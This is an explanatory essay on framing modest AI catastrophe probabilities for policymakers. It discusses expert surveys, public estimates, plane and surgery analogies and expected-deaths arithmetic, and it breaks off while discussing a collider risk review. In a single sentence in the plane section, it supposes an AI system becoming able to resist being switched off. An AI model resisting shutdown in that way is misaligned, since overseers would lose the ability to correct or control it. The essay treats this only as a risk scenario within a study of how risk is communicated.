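# Framing devices for presenting modest AI catastrophe probabilities to policymakers

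## What are policymakers being told, and why is a bare percentage thought to fail?

Researchers who build AI and forecasters who study it sometimes estimate the probability that it ends in catastrophe. Most estimates fall between a fraction of one percent and a few tens of percent. Each is a credence, meaning a degree of belief written as a probability, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count from. An insurer's accident rate, by contrast, is a frequency measured in data. AI researchers usually call this credence "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom.

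Advocates of stronger AI policy fear that an official who hears "1%" will treat it as no risk. So they use framing devices to restate the number, perhaps by describing a plane with the same chance of crashing or by giving a count of expected deaths. A framing device is a comparison, conversion or scenario meant to change how seriously people take a risk estimate.

### The LEAP forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) defines its terms more precisely than most forecasts do. It is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the medians from the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

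The survey defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population that means more than 800 million deaths, so an AI-designed pandemic that killed 100 million people would not count.

Experts answered separately for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers and no more than that. In the rapid one it equals or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

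| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the gap between the rows as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the factor is 12.5, though both numbers are very small. Both rows are forecasts conditional on a speed of progress, so neither is the panel's overall probability of catastrophe, which would also require a probability for each speed.

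The same panel gives very different answers when the threshold for catastrophe changes. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, against 35% for the public. For a catastrophe on the 10%-of-humanity scale from any cause by 2100, the median expert said 15%, assuming rapid AI progress. Experts attribute about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

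Surveys of AI risk define "catastrophe" differently, which can mislead people who compare their results. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, found at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. LEAP's figures are much lower, at 0.08% to 1% by 2030. But the MIT study counts either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, according to an announcement headed *New paper*. LEAP's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher, and financial losses alone don't meet its definition.

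An older benchmark, the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, does share LEAP's definition. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. These forecasts weren't conditional on the speed of progress, but they are close to LEAP's forecasts for rapid progress, at least after 2030. The two groups of experts differ, so the comparison can't show whether opinion has changed.

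### Estimates from named people

The numbers that make headlines mostly come from individuals. Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. In a September 2026 post, he wrote that he thinks the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade" (reproduced in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Washington audience that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

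These figures (10%, 10 to 20% and 25%) are probabilities of different things, so they don't show that Amodei is the most worried of the three speakers. Hubinger's is for the death of everyone. Amodei's is for things going "badly", which is left undefined. Since he gave the remaining 75% to things going "really, really well", his 25% has to include every disappointing future as well as the fatal ones. Other speakers use "doom" to mean the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out.

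One person's estimate can more than double depending on which outcome the question names. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in the same ten years. Both estimates appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

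Christiano's time frame is also unusual because it starts when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, whenever that is. Hubinger's decade started in September 2026. Amodei gave no date. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, in the same collection, said about 20% when an interviewer asked for her chance of dying from AI before 2100, a period several decades longer than Hubinger's.

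Speakers also often leave out the conditions behind a probability. LEAP's experts said what speed of progress they were assuming, but a lone p(doom) rarely comes with that information. It also leaves unstated an assumption about how society will respond. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes a complaint from the book's own side of the debate that a high number might come from someone who thinks the world cannot prevent a disaster or from someone who thinks it can but won't, and those two people would give a minister opposite advice.

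Even one speaker's estimates can vary. Hinton put the existential threat above 50% in 2024. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". He has also told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", which raises the separate question of whether the forecasts mean anything.

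Agreeing on definitions would help less than one might hope. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise in which 22 people who disagreed about AI considered the same question, the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, a more than hundredfold disagreement even with identical wording.

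### Rounding down and blowing up

An official who receives the LEAP table with no commentary might treat every probability below some level as zero, a mistake called thresholding. With a cut-off just under 5%, this would zero out every figure for the slow scenario and the 2030 figure for the rapid one. An official who plans only as far as 2030 would then see no risk in either scenario.

Some cut-off is defensible, since a government office faces far more conceivable hazards than it can staff. But a cut-off based on probability alone ignores how much harm a hazard would do. It treats a 1% chance of a late train the same as a 1% chance of 800 million deaths, which is what bothers the advocates. Fortune's *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, considers even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable. *AI Experts on Catastrophe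 Scenarios* treats 5% as far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field.

Official vocabulary makes this kind of rounding easy. Intelligence analysts in Britain and the United States translate probabilities into set phrases so that readers interpret them the same way. The UK intelligence community's probability yardstick uses "remote chance" for everything up to about 5%. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 uses "almost no chance" or "remote" for probabilities from 1% to 5%. On either scale, LEAP's slow and rapid forecasts for 2050, 1% and 5%, can be given the same phrase, although one is five times the other. The 0.08% figure is below the lowest range in the American table. A 10% chance of human extinction would be described to an American reader as "very unlikely". The scales are designed to convey likelihood, so a briefing has to state severity separately,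 and a reader who skims may miss it.

A probability well above 5% can also lose its force when other people's estimates are much higher. Lina Khan put her p(doom) at about 15% in 2023, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and counted herself an optimist. That does sound optimistic next to estimates of 50% or 80%, but a 15% chance of disaster from a product on general sale would ordinarily alarm a regulator.

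The opposite mistake is probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome is while paying little attention to how likely it is. In the best-known treatment of the idea, *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a risk stirs strong emotion, people strongly tend to disregard the small probability that it will happen. He drew on experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and on public reactions to abandoned waste dumps and anthrax. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser suggest that people may value getting rid of two dreadful risks almost equally even when one is 20 times likelier than the other. LEAP's 2050 figures differ by a factor of five, well within that range.

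Rounding down and probability neglect are opposite errors, but in both cases the response stops depending on the number. Someone who rounds down treats both 0.08% and 2% as nothing, while someone subject to probability neglect treats both as an emergency. The obvious cure for rounding down is to make the outcome vivid, but that triggers probability neglect. Sunstein's 2002 paper recommends institutional checks on policies that rest on ungrounded fears, but also suggests that governments could exploit probability neglect to draw attention to risks that deserve it. In a later magazine essay, *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein remarks that people who focus directly on the worst case are likely to try to avoid it. He hoped that understanding how people judge risks would help to fight both "hysteria and neglect". A framing device that did so would leave its audience more worried about 5% than about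 1%, which is harder than just making them worried.

### September 2026

Until recently this was mostly a problem for specialists. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and announced on the social platform X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied within a day that Coxon was correct, and gave his figure of more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that the figure was a personal estimate and not a company forecast.

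Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. A comparable resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). The number Coxon gave probably doesn't explain the difference, since Amodei's 25% a year earlier had drawn no similar reaction. Lichtenberg points to timing. By September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes and many blamed them for electricity prices, so the warning reached people who already disliked the industry. He also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

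Axios observed that researchers can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, whereas the public increasingly heard it as a safety alarm. Some took it as a threat. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

Politicians disagree about the risk. Senator Ted Cruz called it "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned against getting caught up in a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. President Trump said he had no concerns when asked about AI and human extinction on 10 September. Four days later he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", in a post quoted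 in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already been telling Washington that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

These dismissals matter for the advocates' theory because they don't look like thresholding. Trump and Huang rejected the claim that produced the 10%, rather than accepting a 10% risk and rounding it down. The AI researcher Gary Marcus rejected it on more technical grounds, saying he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Such listeners need an argument about how the catastrophe would happen, which restating the percentage doesn't supply. Framing devices can only help with people who roughly accept the number but don't respond to it.

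### Restating a number and adding to it

For those people, advocates have four main families of framing.

- An everyday analogy puts the listener on board a plane that may crash.
- An expected-deaths calculation multiplies the probability by the number of people the event would kill.
- A safety-target comparison sets the figure against the risk that regulators tolerate from a nuclear plant or an airliner.
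- A conditional framing leads with what follows if AI advances quickly.

Some framing devices only restate the probability. "1% by 2050", "1 in 100 by 2050" and "a 99% chance of reaching 2050 without a catastrophe" give the same information, so anyone who accepts one has to accept the others, even if they sound different. Converting the figure into a yearly risk also comes close to restating it, but requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over the years.

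Other framings add a claim that the forecast does not contain, so a listener can accept the forecast and still reject the claim. The plane analogy implies that passengers can choose whether to board and lose little by staying on the ground, and both points are disputed for AI. A safety-target comparison assumes that a limit written for reactors is also right for software. Calculating expected deaths is simple arithmetic, but saying that a 1% chance of 800 million deaths deserves the same effort as 8 million certain deaths is a moral judgment. The conditional framing adds no claim as long as the speaker states the condition. LEAP's 10% is a figure for the year 2100 in a world where AI has equalled the best humans by 2030, so a speaker who says only that "experts put the risk at 10%" is making a new and larger claim.

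## Is a small chance of AI catastrophe like boarding a plane that may crash?

The comparison comes from *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), a New York Times guest essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They ask readers whether they would still board a plane if "half the engineers who built it" said there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on it.

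In the next paragraph, they wrote that half of the more than 700 researchers in a 2022 survey had put the chance of human extinction from AI, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more. They added that technology companies were now racing "to put all of humanity on that plane". Harris repeated the figure in a video talk, *The AI Dilemma*, and promoted the talk on Twitter with a picture of a crashed airliner.

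As an argument, it runs like this:

1. If half the engineers who built a plane put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%, a sensible person won't board.
2. Half the researchers who build AI put the chance of extinction, or something about as bad, at 10% or more.
3. Letting companies race to build more powerful AI is like boarding, in every respect that matters to the decision.
4. So humanity shouldn't let them race.

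Hardly anyone disputes the opening claim about the plane. The conclusion is also milder than it first looks, since the essay argues that AI should advance at "whatever speed enables us to get this right". That is closer to delaying a flight for an inspection than to giving up flying. The problems are with the two claims in between, about what researchers believe and whether AI is enough like a plane.

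### Who the engineers were

The survey was the work of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the summer of 2022 it heard from 738 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. It surveyed a larger group in the autumn of 2023. Both rounds asked about extinction in several ways and gave different versions of the question to different people at random. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report both sets of results:

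| What the question asked about | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Share giving 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
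| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The essay's "half" must come from the question about losing control, the only one in 2022 with a median of 10%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the numbers and found that only 81 people, half of the 162 who answered, had said 10% or higher. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* quotes her count, calls the essay's claim false and asks the New York Times to correct it.

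The complaint about wording is fair, because a reader of the essay would think that some 350 researchers had given the gloomy answer. The complaint about sample size is weaker, because a random sample of 162 people can represent 738 fairly well, with a usual margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. A larger sample was also available. Grace (2022) reports in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that 48% of 559 respondents, or roughly 270 people, gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome.

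The essay did pick the highest of the three medians, though. That result is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Grace called this weird and suggested that it might be an accident of who got which question, since the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2023 figures support that explanation. The shares giving 10% or more were 51% and 47%, a gap small enough to arise by chance. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this small difference was enough to change the median from 5% to 10%, which makes the median a fragile headline figure when the share is so close to 50%.

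Non-response is a more serious worry. Only 17% of the researchers contacted in 2022 took part, and those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond, which would skew the result. If all the others would have answered zero, which is implausible, the "half" would shrink to less than a tenth.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers the concern about enthusiasts skewing the results in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with evidence from 2023. That year the group wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues and offered them payment, and 15% took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that it would ask about extinction, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was still 5% among respondents who had given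 little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts can't have produced that figure.

Her defence fits the 2023 survey much better than the 2022 survey cited in the essay. In 2022, only 73% of those who started the survey finished it, and only 311 of the 738 respondents answered either of the questions that explicitly named extinction. Harari and colleagues relied on this weaker survey, though they had no other at the time. Someone making their argument today could cite the 2023 finding that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more.

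Other critics object to asking the question at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some made respondents assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. The question in the table's top row does require that assumption, but the three that name extinction don't. His refusal is one example of non-response by opinion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Several critics also distrust the group's funding, some of which comes from effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity.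 Grace replies that there is little incentive to please funders when money for such work is easy to find.

Techdirt also criticized the survey because no peer-reviewed journal had published it. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* later published it, in October 2025.

Grace concedes that she can't tell how much of the 5% is for extinction itself, because the questions cover "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some respondents wrote in that they had other disasters in mind. This ambiguity matters a good deal for the plane comparison, because everyone on the essay's plane dies, whereas some of the researchers may have been picturing a world in which people are alive but no longer in charge.

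### Later and rival surveys

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still promising the results "soon". The main rival survey, from University College London, was covered by Nature's news briefing in 2025. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. They think surveys that ask for probabilities of catastrophe hide how varied and uncertain researchers' views are, so they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while the most common answer, malicious use, was given by 11%. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the same team calls the results a corrective to media hype.

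AI Impacts and the London survey's team, O'Donovan and colleagues, have argued about whose survey is better. AI Impacts gives response rates of 15% for its own survey and 4% for the London one, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6% for theirs. The two London figures are based on different counts. The 15% and 7.6% both include everyone who started the questionnaire. Among people who finished, the rates were about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for London. AI Impacts had the higher response rate on either count, but by less than its own comparison suggests.

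The surveys don't contradict each other, so the argument matters less than it seems. A person can worry most about disinformation and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. Many of the AI Impacts respondents seem to have held both views. In 2023, 86% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list. Similarly, many airline passengers worry mainly about missing their connection, but that isn't evidence of how likely a crash is. The London result does weaken the stronger claim that the typical AI researcher is deeply worried about extinction. The 3% is also a narrow count, because the team separately coded worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). Adding them all gives at most 12%, and less if some answers fell under several headings.

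Older surveys found similar concern to AI Impacts, though at somewhat lower levels. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In another, from 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

### What the passenger should believe

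If half the engineers say 10% and the other half say zero, the average is (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 0%) = 5%. If the first half say *at least* 10%, the average is at least 5%. So a speaker who shortens "half of AI researchers say at least 10%" to "AI researchers say 10%" has doubled the minimum average implied by the original statement.

In 2022, 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more, 25% gave zero, and 27% gave something in between. With those shares, the mean could have been as low as about 5%, but it was 14%. The people who answered 10% or more must therefore have averaged at least 23%, even if everyone in the middle group answered just under 10%. The median was 5%, so the essay's 10% matches neither the median nor the mean. A year later the mean had dropped to 9% and the median was still 5%.

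Both averages are defensible. The median counts answers of 11% and 99% equally, as "more than 5%", which limits the influence of a few extreme answers. The mean gives those answers their full weight, which is sensible if some of the people who gave them might know something the others don't. The survey's median of 5% falls within the LEAP experts' range of 2% to 10% for 2100, although LEAP asked only about deaths, not about loss of control over humanity's future.

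The choice among these estimates wouldn't change a passenger's decision. Nobody would board a plane with a 14% or 5% chance of crashing, or even a 0.08% chance, which is LEAP's lowest figure, for a catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow. At that rate, 1 in 1,250, an airport with 1,250 departures a day would lose one plane a day on average. Aviation regulators demand far better odds.

The plane comparison's biggest weakness as a way to inform officials is that people would be horrified and refuse to board at any probability in the range of serious forecasts, so it can't help them tell a 1% risk from a 10% one. But it can stop people from rounding 1% down to nothing, because it reminds them that they already treat far smaller chances of death as intolerable when they could take a train instead.

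### Where AI is unlike a plane

Giansiracusa (2023), a mathematician, called the plane comparison "wildly misleading" in an often admiring critique of the essay on Twitter. He wrote that flight safety is based on well-understood physics and a lot of data, while estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers".

One reply is that missing data doesn't make a plane safer. If an aircraft had never flown and its designers couldn't explain why it would stay up, an inspector would ground it without asking for a percentage. That's a good reply, but it makes the 10% redundant, because the inspector is acting on the absence of tests. Harari and colleagues make a better comparison for this purpose two paragraphs later, when they point out that drug companies can't sell new medicines without rigorous safety checks. Giansiracusa loved that comparison. Grace makes a more modest case for the number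 itself, arguing that people used to assume nobody who worked in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to show this was wrong. People dispute whether such guesses deserve any more trust than that.

Giansiracusa also suspected the engineers' motives. He argued that an airline gains nothing by telling customers that flying is dangerous, but AI experts benefit when people think their technology is all-powerful. Ball made a similar charge in 2026 in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. The suspicion has some basis when applied to executives. When Hubinger gave his figure that September, Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that some people took his post for fear marketing. The suspicion is less convincing when applied to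 the people in the surveys. In the London sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Those who worked for companies were more likely than the rest to say that the public worries *too much* about AI's risks, the opposite of what we would expect if they were using fear as marketing.

A passenger can also walk away, but it isn't clear that a society can. If one country stops building advanced AI and another carries on, people in the first country are still exposed to whatever the second one builds. Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk is 10% and that each of two countries contributes half of it. A country that stops alone reduces its citizens' risk to roughly 5%, but gives up the benefits of advanced AI and perhaps some military security. Harari and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They respond to the fear of losing to China by arguing that releasing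 uncontrolled AI could itself make the West lose. That might be right, but it is a claim about geopolitics that the plane analogy doesn't support.

The lack of an exit can also strengthen the essay's moral complaint. Most people never chose to board, and a few companies are deciding for them. A gamble that people may reasonably take for themselves looks much worse when someone else takes it for them. So the comparison is more useful for showing why people might object to the race than for helping any one government decide what to do about it.

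The plane analogy also leaves out the benefits of arriving. Air travellers usually stand to gain a holiday or a meeting, so almost any serious chance of death outweighs the trip, whereas AI might cure diseases. The essay acknowledges this near the end, but adds that a "skyscraper of benefits" is no use if the foundation collapses. An honest version of its opening would have the engineers mention the possible benefits too. The surveyed researchers gave the benefits more weight than the essay does. In 2023, 68% of them thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and the median chance they gave to an *extremely good* outcome was 10%, twice the figure for an extremely bad one. In the London survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI matched or outweighed the risks.

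Those engineers weren't telling people to stay off the plane, either. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, about a third preferred something slower, including only 5% who chose much slower, and the rest chose the current speed or a faster one. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. If that finding holds up, it supports the essay's conclusion more strongly than the 10% figure did, because it addresses whether to board the plane and not just the odds of a crash.

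Defenders of the plane analogy can answer the point about benefits by separating whether to fly from when to fly. A passenger who waits for a safer flight to the same place loses only time. This defence depends on whether a delay would make AI safer and what people would lose by waiting, both of which the analogy leaves out.

Finally, a flight is a single event that lasts a few hours, whereas the forecasts cover decades. Passengers can do little after take-off, but governments and companies can watch how AI develops, fix what goes wrong and change course. Any forecast for 2100 already includes a guess about how well they will do this. The essay's 10% had no deadline. When AI Impacts limited one version of its question to the next hundred years, 41% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. The best defence of the essay's comparison is that correction may become impossible after some point,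 such as when an AI system becomes able to resist being switched off. Boarding would then stand for passing that point. But people who picture themselves boarding a plane will think that the point is today, and the survey gives them no grounds for thinking so.

### Roulette, an asteroid and Boeing

Other writers have changed the image, and each change fixes one problem and usually creates another.

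In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, the odds in Russian roulette. That figure covers all causes, and his estimate for AI alone was one in ten. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has also used Russian roulette to accuse AI companies of gambling with everyone else's lives.

Russian roulette emphasizes recklessness. A player wins nothing except survival, so the comparison is less fair than the plane to anyone who thinks AI will do a lot of good. Its advantage is that people can play more than once, which suits a technology that arrives as a series of ever more powerful models. With one bullet in ten chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player has a 52% chance of being dead after seven rounds. But policymakers may then mistake Ord's one in ten, which covers a whole century,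 for the risk from each new model, and so greatly overstate the danger.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, used the same survey in an asteroid analogy. In a 2023 essay for Time, he imagined an approaching asteroid to which half of all astronomers gave at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and he expected humanity to rush to deflect it. The analogy avoids the problem of refusal, because nobody can opt out of an impact and the only sensible response is a joint one. But an asteroid comes whether people want it or not, and no company profits from steering it towards Earth. Deflecting one costs money but doesn't require giving up benefits that AI might bring, such as a cure for cancer. Astronomers can also get a much better estimate by tracking an asteroid for a few more weeks, which AI researchers can't do. The analogy doesn't make the survey's figure more reliable, and Techdirt wanted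 Time to print a correction as well.

The newest version came out of the alarm of September 2026. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that there is a one-in-ten chance "the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe", and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. This is in some ways the most careful version. The warning comes from one responsible employee instead of half of a surveyed profession, as it did in Hubinger's case. The danger also lies in aircraft that don't exist yet, just as Hubinger worried more about future superintelligence than about today's chatbots. The reader can therefore take today's flight and still demand that Boeing stop work on the next model. But the analogy relies on one man's estimate, and a passenger would also want to know what the rest of the safety department thought.

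### Turbojets and surgery

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his part in developing modern AI and is one of the best-known sceptics about extinction, also compares AI to aircraft. He has argued that it makes no sense to demand a way of controlling superhuman AI before anyone knows how to build it. Nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make long-haul jets safe, because the turbojet hadn't been invented. Jets later became extremely safe through decades of engineering, without a general theory of safety worked out in advance.

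Harari and colleagues ask whether to board a finished plane. LeCun gives a real answer to their essay by asking what anyone could usefully have done about the plane's safety before its design existed. He is right that a good deal of safety knowledge comes from building things, and that today's reliable aircraft would have looked impossible to a pessimist of the 1920s.

But aviation learned much of what it knows from crashes. Each one killed at most a few hundred people, and afterwards investigators could examine the wreckage and engineers could change the design. This works only if the early failures are survivable, so the disagreement is about whether AI will have small accidents before it has an enormous one. LEAP's experts give LeCun some support, since they think a smaller AI disaster by 2050 (62%) is far likelier than a catastrophe (1% to 5%). That suggests most of them expect accidents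 that people can learn from, although the survey didn't ask which kind would come first. The other half of the comparison, that AI is where aviation was in 1925, has become hard to maintain. Axios describes "breathtaking leaps" within a single year in how independently AI systems can act and how far they can speed up AI research itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to raise concern about superintelligence, objects that such comparisons leave out its benefits. In a 2026 paper on when to build it, he argues that developing superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ageing and ordinary disease, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent the deaths they cause.

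Simple arithmetic shows how much this changes. Take a person who can expect to live another 40 years. Suppose that superintelligence either kills her at once, with probability *p*, or extends her remaining life to *L* years. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should accept the gamble when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > 40.

At the essay's 10% risk, *L* has to be only a little over 44 years, so fewer than five extra years would justify the operation. She should accept any risk of death below 50% if success would double her remaining life to 80 years, and any risk below 90% if it would give her 400 years. The same person who refused to board the plane at a 0.08% risk would then accept an operation that is more likely than not to kill her, solely because she stands to gain more from it.

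The surgery comparison also has gaps. The value of *L* is at least as much of a guess as *p*, so a sceptic who calls the 10% made up should say the same of the 400 years. The trade also depends on age. Someone with five years left has little to lose, while a healthy child has a whole life at stake, and averaging their interests wouldn't justify operating on both at once. Nor have eight billion people consented to the risk, as surgical patients do. Finally, most operations can wait, and if surgeons are improving quickly, a patient in stable condition may do well to let them practise first. Bostrom himself leaves room for a pause shortly before the most powerful systems go into full use.

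The deepest objection is that humanity as a whole doesn't have the fatal condition that the surgery is meant to treat. Bostrom's argument deliberately considers the interests of people alive now, who will all die without the operation, but humanity could survive for a very long time without it. Someone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because it kills eight billion people can find the surgery reasonable even at quite high odds of death. But someone who thinks it is bad mainly because nobody would come afterwards sees a healthy patient and will question why surgery is needed.

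## What does multiplying a probability by the lives at stake show?

Advocates who want something more exact than the doomed plane analogy can use expected deaths, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If a ferry carrying 500 people has a 1% chance of sinking and killing everyone aboard, the expected deaths are five, although the actual toll will be either 500 or zero. The calculation puts rare, enormous disasters on the same scale as common, small ones.

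The forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected for LEAP are easy to convert. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, LEAP's 10% threshold comes to 830 million deaths. Multiplying that by the median expert's probabilities gives these minimum figures for expected deaths:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 664,000 | 8.3 million | 16.6 million |
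| Rapid | 8.3 million | 41.5 million | 83 million |

The columns overlap, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050, so adding them would count the same deaths twice. Even the smallest figure is about the population of Boston, and it comes from the 0.08% probability, which an official would be most likely to round down to zero.

All six figures are minimums, because the experts gave the chance of passing a threshold, not the number of deaths beyond it. If a catastrophe were certain to cause extinction, every figure would be ten times higher, and the 10% forecast would mean 830 million expected deaths instead of 83 million. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of extinction at 3%. At today's population, the 3% gives 249 million expected deaths, and the other nine percentage points give at least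 75 million. Subtracting one median from another is rough, but with these minimum tolls, extinction accounts for a quarter of the probability and about three-quarters of the expected deaths.

The total is much larger still if it includes people not yet born. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, made a deliberately crude estimate. If ten billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could carry on for the billion years the Earth has left, destroying it now would mean losing 10<sup>17</sup> lives, or a hundred million billion. A 1% chance of that is a million billion expected deaths. At this scale it hardly matters whether the probability is 0.08% or 10%, since no budget could match the expected loss in either case.

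### A collider and 120 expected deaths

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, was writing about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to switch it on, some people feared that it might make a "strangelet", a speck of unfamiliar matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) recounts that the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. Their *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a disaster. For example, a strangelet would probably carry a positive charge and so would repel the nuclei it needed to absorb.

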